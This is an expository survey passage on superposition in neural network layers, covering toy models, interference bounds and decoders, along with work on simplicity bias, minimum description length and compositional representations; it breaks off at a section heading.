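A layer with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than d features there, some of them must overlap and interfere with each other. Rotating the feature directions can hide features from a search over single neurons, but it doesn't raise this limit. Representing the extra features can still be worth the interference because most features are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features are rarely present together.

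### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues built a model small enough to show when training produces overlapping directions. Its input x is an artificial list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the n strengths into an activation h of only d numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, turns h back into n numbers:

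h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, which measures how strongly each feature seems to be present. Training adjusts W and the offsets b to minimise

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over many inputs, where Iᵢ is a fixed importance for feature i. The researchers choose the sparsity and the importances, train the model and look at the columns of W. They know what the true features are because they made them up, which isn't possible with a language model.

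Without the ReLU, the best solution gives each of the d most important features its own perpendicular direction and drops the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the solution depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the model represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

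Two features can be stored in opposite directions because their strengths are never negative. If only one is present, with strength 1, the dot product with its own direction is 1 and the dot product with its partner's direction is −1, which the ReLU replaces with zero. The features are misread only when both are present, because they then cancel.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate how much such a pair reduces error. Suppose a layer has one dimension, and two independent features are each on with probability p. If the dimension represents only the first feature and the model always reads the second as 0, the expected squared error is p. If the features share the dimension as an opposite pair, both readings are wrong whenever both features are on, so the expected error is 2p². When p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.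 Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the model reads the missing feature as its average value instead of 0. Sharing works well for rare features because it causes errors only when both are on, which happens far less often than one of them being on.

The loss has the same structure when there are many features. Without the ReLU, it behaves like

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

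The first sum shrinks as the directions approach full length, which is the benefit of representing more features. The second sum is the interference, and negative overlaps add to it as much as positive ones. With the ReLU, and with a single feature present at strength 1, the interference becomes

Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps now cost nothing. A small positive overlap also costs nothing if the offset bⱼ is negative enough to cancel it.

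The pentagon uses this offset. If the directions have length one, a single feature at full strength gives a dot product of 1 with its own direction, 0.31 with the two neighbouring directions, which are 72 degrees away, and −0.81 with the other two, which are 144 degrees away. The ReLU removes the negative values, and an offset of −0.31 removes the false positive ones but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Making the directions longer can bring this back to 1, though weaker features will still read too low. The trained models' solution is a compromise, with a slight negative offset and slightly longer directions.

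Importance and frequency determine which features share dimensions. In models with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features start to share first, and the most important ones keep their own dimensions until all features are very rare. The arrangement of features can change abruptly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five otherwise equal features about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon they had formed collapsed into two opposite pairs and the rare feature dropped out. This happens at the point where the loss of the new arrangement falls below that of the pentagon.

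Features that tend to occur together are poor candidates for sharing dimensions, and the trained models mostly avoid overlap between them. If there is room, the models give these features perpendicular directions. With less room, the directions end up side by side, and with still less, the two features merge into one direction that represents their sum. Features that never occur together end up opposite each other. One model had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always occurred together. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and almost all the overlap was between the sets. If language models have the same pattern, the features present in any one text may interfere with each other much less than the total number of features suggests.

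### Three colours in a plane

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to illustrate what overlap can destroy. Take three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, and give them directions 120 degrees apart in a plane:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the point (1/3, 0). Medium salmon, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), lands on the same point, because its green and blue together contribute (−2/3, 0). No decoder can distinguish the two colours, because it receives the same two numbers for both. The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of red, green and blue never moves the point. Salmon is dark red with 2/3 of each added. For the same reason, white lands on the same point as black.

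The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three amounts may be above zero. The only way to change a colour without moving its point is to add or subtract equal amounts of all three. If one amount is already zero, adding makes all three positive and subtracting makes one negative, and neither is allowed. Each point therefore belongs to exactly one permitted colour. However, this restriction removes salmon and white from the palette.

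A point can identify a colour even when the toy model's readout gets the colour wrong. Full-strength yellow, with amounts (1, 1, 0), is stored at (1/2, √3/2). Its dot products with the three directions are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU returns yellow at half the right strength. Another decoder could subtract the lowest dot product from all three and multiply the results by 2/3, which gives exactly (1, 1, 0). When only one primary is present, as in pure red, the ReLU readout is already exact.

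### How many features can be active at once?

The colour directions overlap by −1/2, and no arrangement of three directions in a plane does better. For n directions of length one in d dimensions, the Welch-Rankin bound states that the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

With n = 3 and d = 2, this gives 1/2. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it gives √(900 / 99,900), or about 0.095. Even in the best arrangement, a feature at full strength changes the reading of some other feature by almost a tenth.

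The bound hardly rises as features are added, and however large n becomes, it stays below 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions. Only equiangular tight frames reach the bound. In these arrangements, the directions cover the space evenly and every pair overlaps by the same amount. But if somewhat larger overlaps are acceptable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with d, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The number of features that can be active at the same time is more tightly limited, because their interference adds up.

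Ivanitskiy and colleagues worked out this limit for features that are either on or off. They count the toy model's readout as correct when its nonzero outputs are exactly the features that are on. For equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 directions, they prove that the readout is correct for every combination of up to about √d/2 features when n is much larger than d. Above that number of features, it always fails for at least one combination.

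In one example, 50 features are stored in 25 dimensions, and every pair overlaps by 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are on, the readout for each is at least 5/7, because in the worst case the other two each subtract 1/7. The readout for a feature that is off is at most 3/7, so a threshold between the two values separates them. With four features on, both values can be 4/7, and no threshold works for every combination. The same code still gives the right answer for at least one combination of six features, because some of the interference cancels.

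When features are active at random, their interference usually partly cancels. If each of k active features contributes about 1/√d with a random sign, the total interference is around √k/√d, compared with k/√d in the worst case. For directions that cover the space evenly and overlap little, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the readout succeeds with high probability when the number of active features is well below d/log n. In a wide layer, this is far more than √d. The theorem is of little use at small sizes because its constants are strict. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, for example, it can't guarantee success 90% of the time even if the features overlap as little as possible. The readout may still work in practice, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

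### What a decoder can read

The same code can look nearly perfect or half useless, depending on the decoder. Shi and colleagues show this with the two features that share one dimension. The activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are 1 when the features are on and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), and it explains a share of

1 − p/(1 − p)

of each feature's variance. This is 89% if the features are on 10% of the time and 99% if they are on 1% of the time.

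The best linear decoder, which multiplies h by 1/2 and adds a constant, explains exactly half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. For rare features, it reads f₁ as about 0.5 when only f₁ is on and about −0.5 when only f₂ is on. A larger multiplier would improve the first reading but make the second worse. The ReLU avoids this conflict by setting the second reading to zero. If a linear probe reads a feature poorly, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. A sparse autoencoder uses the same kind of decoder as the toy model, a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so it can find features that a linear probe reads poorly.

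Linear readouts also need much more width when many features are active. According to Shi and colleagues, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that the width one fixed linear map needs to read every combination of k active features to a given accuracy grows nearly as k², but only logarithmically with the total number of features. Going from 10 to 100 active features therefore takes roughly a hundred times the width, while adding a million rarely active features requires little extra width.

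Sparse optimisation needs less width. It searches for a small set of active features that together produce the observed activation, and a width of about k × log(n/k) is enough if the feature directions are suitable. But the search takes more computation than a single weighted sum. Good separation between pairs of directions also doesn't guarantee that they are suitable. For example, the three colours are as far apart as possible, yet white and black still share a point.

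| Readout | How many features can be active in a layer of width d | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | close to √d, apart from logarithms | every combination |
| Weighted sum and ReLU, equiangular directions | about √d/2 if n is much larger than d | every combination |
| Weighted sum and ReLU, evenly spread directions | on the order of d/log n | nearly all random combinations |
| Sparse optimisation, suitable directions | on the order of d/log(n/k) | every combination |

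The rows measure success differently. The ReLU results only require the decoder to identify which on-off features are active, while the results for linear maps and sparse optimisation also require it to recover the features' strengths. A network that makes occasional mistakes could hold more features than is possible under the limits that require every combination of features to be decoded correctly.

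### Storing features and computing with them

Storing many features in a layer is of little use unless later layers can compute with them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute absolute values while its features are in superposition, so overlap doesn't rule out computation. But computing with overlapping features takes many more resources than storing them.

Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for certain families of yes-or-no tasks. Storing n yes-or-no features takes on the order of log n dimensions. But if a fixed-depth network must be able to compute any task in the family, d neurons can produce at most on the order of d²/log d outputs. Leaving constants aside, a million features take about 20 dimensions to store and about 3,000 neurons to compute.

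The limits on computing and storing features differ because of the weights. A layer with d neurons has about d² weights, each holding a limited number of bits, and these must specify which inputs each output depends on. Storing features doesn't require this, because an earlier layer has already computed them. In terms of description length, the limit on computation applies to the length of the program, while the limit on storage applies to the data. The result covers networks that must be able to compute every task in a family, so a single task with a simple structure may need far fewer neurons.

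Superposition's high capacity is therefore mainly for storing results. The exponential number of nearly perpendicular directions does not imply that a layer can compute exponentially many different things.

### Changing the amount of sharing

If a lack of room causes the overlap, then more neurons should reduce it, even if the number of weights stays the same. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested this on a task with 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four. The correct answer is yes if all four inputs in at least one group are on. A network with eight hidden neurons got 78.7% of test cases right. They then split each neuron into two, divided its input connections between them and continued training, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random, and to 99.4% when they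 kept the connections for each group together.

A random division helps because it makes collisions between groups much rarer. Two groups collide when one neuron has connections to all eight of their inputs. If each neuron keeps half of its connections, the chance of this falls by a factor of about 2⁸ = 256. But there are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128. By the same reasoning, most groups should still have some neuron that receives all four of their inputs, provided there are enough neurons.

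Eight neurons would have been enough to give each group its own neuron, though, so the original network did poorly because of the solution that training found, not because it strictly lacked space. Kong and colleagues also found gains in image classifiers, mostly where many features competed for few neurons, but they left transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to future work. The result means that the number of weights and the number of neurons can be limited separately, so a network with few weights can still spread its features across many neurons.

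Mixture-of-experts models divide a layer into smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each input. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared toy versions with ordinary (dense) models that had the same total number of parameters. The dense model had 20 dimensions for 100 features, and the mixtures divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model represented the most features per dimension. The mixtures represented about as many features as they had dimensions, and fewer as the number of experts rose.

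Features in different experts can't interfere with each other directly, which makes the mixture easier to analyze. But the dense model reconstructed its inputs more accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, because it used superposition to represent more features. The difference shrank as the number of experts grew. At least in this toy setting, less sharing means slightly less expressiveness for the same number of parameters. The sharp transitions between dropping, sharing and separating features also disappeared with more than one expert, so the rules from the original toy model can't be applied unchanged even to a closely related model.

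Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered slightly to cause errors, reduces sharing in another way. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) starts from Gorton and Lewis's (2025) finding that adversarially trained models have less superposition. In its toy models, which had 100 features and 20 dimensions, the adversarially trained models simply represented fewer features. When 30 features had a high amplitude and 70 a low one, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. With ordinary training, the model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity.

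The way Elimadi built the data made this result close to inevitable. The strong features are 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the size of the attack is a tenth of the average length of the input. When features are zero 90% of the time, about three strong features are on at once, which makes the attack roughly 1 in size. No weak feature is ever stronger than 0.2, so the attack can drown out any of them. He also tested only the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently makes the model drop more features. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require features whose vulnerability depends less directly on their amplitude.

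### Evidence from trained language models

Language models probably represent more features than they have dimensions, but the evidence is indirect, and there is much less evidence that they share the specific geometry of the toy models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspected that the pentagons and other regular shapes were partly peculiar to their setup.

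Ivanitskiy and colleagues are more confident and write that there is "ample evidence" that superposition emerges in practice. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, the vector for "tie" is approximately a sum of several directions, the most important of which lie near words for clothing and words for competition results. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to break activations of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B into interpretable parts. Some weight matrices in GPT-2 resemble equiangular tight frames, the arrangements that keep interference low.

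None of these findings is a direct count of the features a network represents. Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. To show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, researchers would then have to recover that many features. This is easy to check in a toy model, but in a language model researchers first have to estimate the directions, and the estimate depends on the method. A sparse autoencoder with 25,000 latents will return 25,000 directions for a layer of width 768, and most of these must overlap whether or not the network has that many features.

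Good scores for the latents on several common evaluations can't confirm that the learned directions belong to the network. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who kept the directions of sparse autoencoders close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones, so the evaluations barely distinguish learned directions from nearly random ones.

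Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence, because either a rotation or random starting weights can produce them. Lecomte and colleagues (2024, summarised by Shi and colleagues) found that neurons in small networks can respond to several features even when every feature could have had its own dimension. The starting weights sometimes align two features with the same neuron, and training does not separate them. Something similar may have happened in Kong and colleagues' eight-neuron network.

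Another kind of evidence is how performance changes with network size. If one toy-model argument is right, a network's loss should fall in proportion to 1/width, because features interfere less as the layer grows. According to Shi and colleagues, measurements on language models fit this relationship, but nobody has established that interference is the reason. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

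Some features of language models also don't correspond to a single direction. Shi and colleagues mention concepts that span several dimensions and quantities that vary along curves. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for overlap. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because they rarely appear in the same text. This is the trade-off the toy model describes. The days of the week might share dimensions because the model represents their order, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. In that case the overlap carries information the network can use, and a method that treats it as interference and separates the days into seven independent features would lose their order.

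## Does training favour short descriptions and reusable parts?

Superposition explains how a layer can hold many features, but not which solution training reaches among those that fit the data. Training might favour solutions that take few bits to describe. It might also favour networks that build their concepts from a few reused parts. These are separate possibilities, because a part saves bits only if it occurs more than once, so a network trained on one narrow task can have a short description without any reusable parts.

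### A bias towards simple functions

Large networks can fit almost any data, including random labels, so a good fit to the training data can't explain why they also do well on new inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this success to a bias that exists before training starts. A network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one.

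They measured this on networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function is a table of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such tables. The complexity K(f) of a function f is roughly the length of its table after compression with a Lempel-Ziv method, which shortens repeated patterns much as a zip file does. The probability that random weights produce f then falls roughly as

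P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

Random weights are about a thousand times less likely to produce a particular function if its table takes ten more bits to describe. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, which cancels this effect. Random weights are therefore about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity, whereas a function drawn uniformly from all the tables would almost certainly be complex.

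The cancellation has to be nearly exact. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in a similar way by using larger initial weights in networks with tanh units (a smooth alternative to ReLU). With initial weights spread eight times as widely, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated because there are so many of them.

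This difference carried over to trained networks. Each network learned the answers for 64 of the 128 inputs and had to predict the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the first 64 answers, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing. When the target function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker bias. The gap narrowed for more complex targets, and both kinds of network did poorly on very complex ones.

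Training itself changed little in these small networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is 0.1% for a 10% error rate and 64 examples. Multiplying this by the probability of each level of complexity under random weights gave a good prediction of the functions that gradient descent found. Larger initial weights again went with more complex functions and more errors in classifiers of handwritten digits, but those networks were too big for the full calculation.

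The bias concerns functions, which are tables of inputs and outputs, and has no direct implications for the activations in between. A network with one neuron for each item and a network that spreads each item over all its neurons can have the same table, and therefore the same K. The results are good evidence about why networks with more weights than data points generalise, but weaker evidence about language models. Mingard and colleagues themselves think that recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases of the training process that go beyond the bias in the initial weights.

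### The shortest network that fits

If training found the network with the shortest description, that network would generalise well on simple data. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) prove this in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* for data generated by short programs in a small language with variables, loops and if-statements. They convert each program into a ReLU network and bound the number of bits needed to describe its weights. A loop can become a long series of similar blocks of weights, but their coding scheme records a repeated block once, along with the number of repetitions. A network with many weights can therefore have a short description.

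The proof works because there are few short descriptions. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate networks, one of which is exactly right. A network that is wrong on 1% of inputs fits n random examples with probability 0.99ⁿ. With about 69,400 examples, the expected number of candidates that are wrong on at least 1% of inputs but fit every example is below 0.01. Any candidate that fits them all is therefore almost certainly more than 99% accurate, even though nobody designed it for the task.

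The paper's main example is a program that checks whether a number up to N is prime. The error rate of the shortest network that fits n examples is at most proportional to ln(N)/n. This bound is weak when n is small, because only about one number in ln(N) is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error rate of only about 1/ln(N). The bound is clearly better than that only when n is much larger than (ln N)², which is about 190 when N is a million. The paper also shows that some wrong labels do limited damage, since the error rate stays roughly proportional to their share.

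The theorem assumes that something has already selected the network with the shortest description. Gradient descent minimises a loss that doesn't include description length, and the proof doesn't imply that it would find this network.

### Starting from a perfect solution

An easier test is to start with a short, exact solution and see whether training keeps it. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tried this on six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One contains strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Others contain matched brackets, nested additions or a fragment of English with relative clauses. For each language, they took a small recurrent network that gives exactly the right probability to every possible next symbol, and trained it further.

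They compared four ways of training the network. Three added a regularisation term to the loss to prevent overfitting. This term was the sum of the absolute values of the weights for L1, the sum of their squares for L2, and the number of bits needed to encode the network for minimum description length (MDL). The whole MDL objective was therefore a description length for the network and the data. The fourth version used no such term, only a cap on the network's size.

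The number of bits changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. In the first experiment, the researchers instead used a genetic algorithm for all four objectives. The algorithm makes many copies of a network, randomly changes their weights or adds or removes units and connections, and keeps the copies that score best. The table gives the size of each network before and after the MDL search, and how far each objective's final network was from the best possible score on test strings.

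| Language | Bits at start | Bits after MDL | MDL gap | L1 gap | L2 gap | Gap without regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
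| Nested additions | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(A negative gap is possible because the test set leaves out very long strings.)

Every finite sample has accidental patterns, so another network can fit it better than the perfect network does. On the first language, the perfect network needs 1,532 bits to describe the training data. The L1 network reduced this to 1,498 bits, but its own description grew from 139 bits to 460. The perfect network scores better under the MDL objective because its total is 1,671 bits, compared with 1,958 for the L1 network. The L1 penalty allows the larger network as long as the weights are small enough.

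MDL did not always preserve a perfect solution, though. On parentheses and brackets, it shortened the network's description by 252 bits and lengthened the description of the training data by only about 9. The total fell, but the smaller network no longer matches the language exactly. If the extra length grows in proportion to the data, the original network would give the shorter total only with a training set at least about 29 times as large. In the toy English task, the MDL network even assigned zero probability to a symbol that occurs in the test set.

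In a second experiment, the genetic algorithm could change only the weights and biases, and the differences between objectives became much smaller on the simplest tasks. All four objectives gave results within 0.2% of the optimum on the first two languages. On matched parentheses, the gap was 0.1% with MDL and between 1.1% and 1.3% with the others. Much of the damage in the first experiment therefore seems to have come from added units and connections, which ordinary training doesn't create.

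The third test used gradient descent, which could run on only three of the perfect networks because the others used functions without usable gradients. With L1, L2 or no regularisation, it consistently moved the weights away from the perfect solution and worsened the test score. Abudy and colleagues conclude that MDL selects perfect solutions whatever the optimiser, but they could run MDL only with genetic search. Their results show that the standard objectives don't keep a network at an exact solution under either genetic search or gradient descent. Whether a differentiable version of MDL would do so under gradient descent remains open.

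The result is compatible with the simplicity bias in random networks. Mingard and colleagues judged functions by their yes-or-no answers, while Abudy and colleagues required exact probabilities, and a network can rank the right symbol first every time while getting the probabilities wrong. The bias may also be too weak to pick out one exact rule. For large models, the experiments are mainly a warning that training may move a network away from an exact rule even when its architecture can express that rule. The networks tested had descriptions of at most a few thousand bits. Genetic search is also hard to scale. In earlier work by Lan and colleagues with the same objective, the search was too weak to find the language of parentheses and brackets.

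### Small weights and long descriptions

L1 and L2 regularisation make weights small, but not necessarily easy to describe. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits of its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, whose numerator and denominator have 1 and 4 binary digits. The weight 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, whose numerator and denominator have 11 and 16. The second weight takes far more bits to describe, but its L1 penalty is less than a quarter of the first's, and its L2 penalty is about a twentieth.

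In principle, one small weight could encode an entire training set in its decimal places. Its L1 and L2 penalties would be small, and it would add only one to a count of nonzero weights, but storing it would take an enormous number of bits. The penalties can also differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and offset while halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged but usually changes the sum of squares.

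A network's description length depends on how precisely its weights have to be stated. In a flat minimum, a region of weights where the loss hardly changes, a few digits for each weight are enough. Chatterjee and Sudijono mention a 1997 hypothesis by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that networks in flat minima generalise well for this reason. If gradient descent tends to end up in flat regions, it could favour shorter descriptions even though its loss doesn't measure description length. Any such tendency can be too weak to keep a network at an exact solution, as the drift in Abudy and colleagues' experiments shows.

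A trained network's description can also be much shorter than a list of its weights, because someone with the same training algorithm could recreate the network from the data. Elmoznino and colleagues use this idea, called prequential coding, to estimate a model's complexity. A sender transmits the data in batches, and after each batch the sender and receiver train the same network on everything sent so far, so later batches take fewer bits. Suppose four equal batches take 60, 30, 12 and 10 bits, and the final network would need 10 bits for each. The total is 112 bits, of which 40 describe the data given the final network. The remaining 72 bits estimate the network's own complexity.

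By this measure, a network with millions of weights is simple if it learns quickly from little data. The full code length is an upper limit, since a better code might be shorter. Elmoznino and colleagues write that trained networks are surprisingly simple in this sense, citing Blier and Ollivier (2018). They add that the same networks often fail on new combinations of familiar things, which suggests that their representations lack reusable parts.

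### A formula for compositional representations

A cow on a beach is a new combination for a network that has only seen cows in fields and people on beaches. If the network represents animals and places as separate parts, it can still represent the scene sensibly. The complexity-based theory of Elmoznino and colleagues measures how far a representation consists of such parts. Their formula is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

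K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that produces a set of activations Z. K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that produces Z when given the sentences W. This second program encodes the function that turns sentences into activations, along with corrections for the function's errors.

Take again the 100 objects with ten shapes and ten colours, and suppose that a layer represents each one with 20 numbers of 8 bits. In one network, the shape determines the first ten numbers and the colour determines the other ten. The function needs a table with 20 entries of ten numbers, or 1,600 bits. In another network, each object has an arbitrary activation, and the table needs 100 entries of 20 numbers, or 16,000 bits. In both cases a sentence takes 6.64 bits, so the sentences for 1,000 activations take 6,644. If there are no errors and the rest of the program is negligible,

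C = (6,644 + 1,600) / 1,600 = 5.2 for the network with separate parts

C = (6,644 + 16,000) / 16,000 = 1.4 for the network with arbitrary activations

The difference grows rapidly with sentence length. With a ten-word vocabulary and six-word sentences, a table that assigns an arbitrary meaning to each sentence has a million entries, while a table of word meanings has ten.

The value of C also depends on how many activations the researcher includes. With 10,000 activations instead of 1,000, the sentences take ten times as many bits but the tables stay the same size, so the arbitrary network scores 5.2, as the other network did with 1,000. If noise means that each activation needs 10 bits of correction, both scores approach (6.64 + 10) / 10, or 1.66, as the number of activations grows, because the tables become negligible. C then no longer distinguishes the two networks. Comparisons are therefore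 meaningful only between sets of equal size, and the sets must not be so large that the corrections take far more bits than the tables.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the formula on artificial representations whose construction they knew. C rose when sentences had more words but the layer width stayed the same. It fell when each word's vector became longer, because the extra complexity came from the words and not from combining them. C also fell when the meaning of a word depended on its neighbours. Topological similarity, a common alternative measure, checks whether similar sentences have similar activations. It fell in the first test and rose in the second, the opposite of C, and it was highest for a vocabulary of a single word, which can't express anything.

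A researcher studying a trained network doesn't know the right sentences in advance, and finding the shortest program is intractable. Elmoznino and colleagues outline an approximation that uses an autoencoder with a discrete code, but they leave its details to future work, along with testing whether networks with a higher C cope better with new combinations. The theory gives the question about reusable parts a precise meaning, but it has not yet been used to measure how compositional a large language model's internal representations are.

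### Languages that have to be learned

Kirby and colleagues' work on the evolution of language suggests when compositional codes should appear. In a simple case, there are four meanings, such as red or blue squares and circles, and four two-letter words (aa, ab, ba and bb). Each meaning can have any word, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible languages. Four are degenerate, using one word for everything. Another 24 give every meaning its own word, and eight of these are compositional, with one letter always giving the shape and the other the colour.

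Compression alone would favour the four degenerate languages. Expressiveness alone would equally favour all 24 languages with a separate word for each meaning, although 16 of them have no systematic structure. In a larger language with ten shapes, ten colours and two-letter words from a ten-letter alphabet, a fully expressive language chosen at random has only about a 3 in 10¹⁴⁵ chance of being compositional. Both pressures together favour compositional languages, which are the most compressible of those that work for communication.

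Kirby and colleagues tested the argument with iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. Pairs of people named unfamiliar pictures for each other. When the same two people kept playing together, their words let them communicate but didn't develop a systematic structure. When each new pair first had to learn the previous pair's words, structure developed over the generations.

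*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren et al., 2020) reports a similar effect in neural networks. A speaker network described an object, and a listener network had to pick it out from several others. In each generation, new networks briefly learned the previous speaker's messages, played the game together, and then produced messages for the next generation to learn. Because networks learn compositional messages faster than arbitrary ones, the short learning phase passed on mainly compositional patterns, and the languages became more compositional with each generation.

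Networks can communicate about new combinations even in a rather unsystematic shared language, given enough different inputs during training. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlation between how compositional the networks' languages were and how well the networks communicated about new combinations. But new networks learned the more compositional languages more easily, even when the new networks had a different architecture. These results support the claim about learnability and weaken the assumption that good generalisation is a sign of reusable parts.

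These experiments concern messages between networks. Inside a single network, the later layers train alongside the earlier ones and never have to learn the earlier layers' code from scratch, so there is no pressure from new learners. Elmoznino and colleagues list periodically resetting a network as one method that could make its solution simpler, and this would restore some of that pressure.

They also suggest that training on many related tasks may have a similar effect. Their later work, *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, makes this more precise. Elmoznino and colleagues compare the best model of a whole, mₓ, with the best models of its two parts, mₐ and m_b, and define the amount of new compositional structure as

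K(mₓ | mₐ, m_b)

or the number of bits needed to state the model of the whole to someone who has the models of the parts. Suppose that one program needs a routine for matrix multiplication and another needs a routine for the length of a vector. The best joint library may define the second routine with the help of the first, which neither program's own library would do. If the two programs are unrelated, the joint library is only the two libraries side by side and the amount is close to zero. It is also close to zero if the second program needs nothing beyond the first one's library. Adding tasks should therefore encourage new reusable parts only if the tasks share structure that each one alone doesn't reveal. The data that language models learn from probably have a lot of structure of this kind, but the definition applies to data and doesn't establish that a trained network uses it.

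### Two networks that draw the same picture

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can produce perfect output even when its internal representations are badly organised. They compared networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Plotting any hidden neuron's output at every point therefore gives another picture, which shows what that neuron contributes.

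The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site bred new ones by mutating and recombining the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks of the same architecture to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the hidden neurons looked very different. In the evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight typically distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a face.

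They describe the trained networks as having a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing in several unconnected places, for example by drawing the left and right halves of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. A fractured representation needs more bits than one that computes one half and mirrors it. A bias towards simple functions can't prevent fracturing, because both networks compute the same function, with the same complexity K(f).

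The comparison shows that gradient descent doesn't automatically find reusable parts, even for a picture that a network can draw with them. It doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause, because the networks also differed in other ways. The evolved networks started small and grew over many generations, and their ancestors had to draw other pictures that people liked. The trained networks had one fixed target from the start, so they had no second picture in which to reuse a part. The choice of pictures also favoured evolution, since visitors found them among those that evolved networks happened to draw.

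Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same problem and that it limits their generalisation, creativity and ability to keep learning. However, a language model trains on an enormous range of texts, so reusing parts would help it much more than it would help a network that draws one skull. Single neurons and weights may also be the wrong units to inspect, because a rotation can make cleanly separated features look mixed. A fair test in a language model would look for the same computation in several places and check whether changing one copy leaves the others unaffected.

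### XORs of arbitrary features

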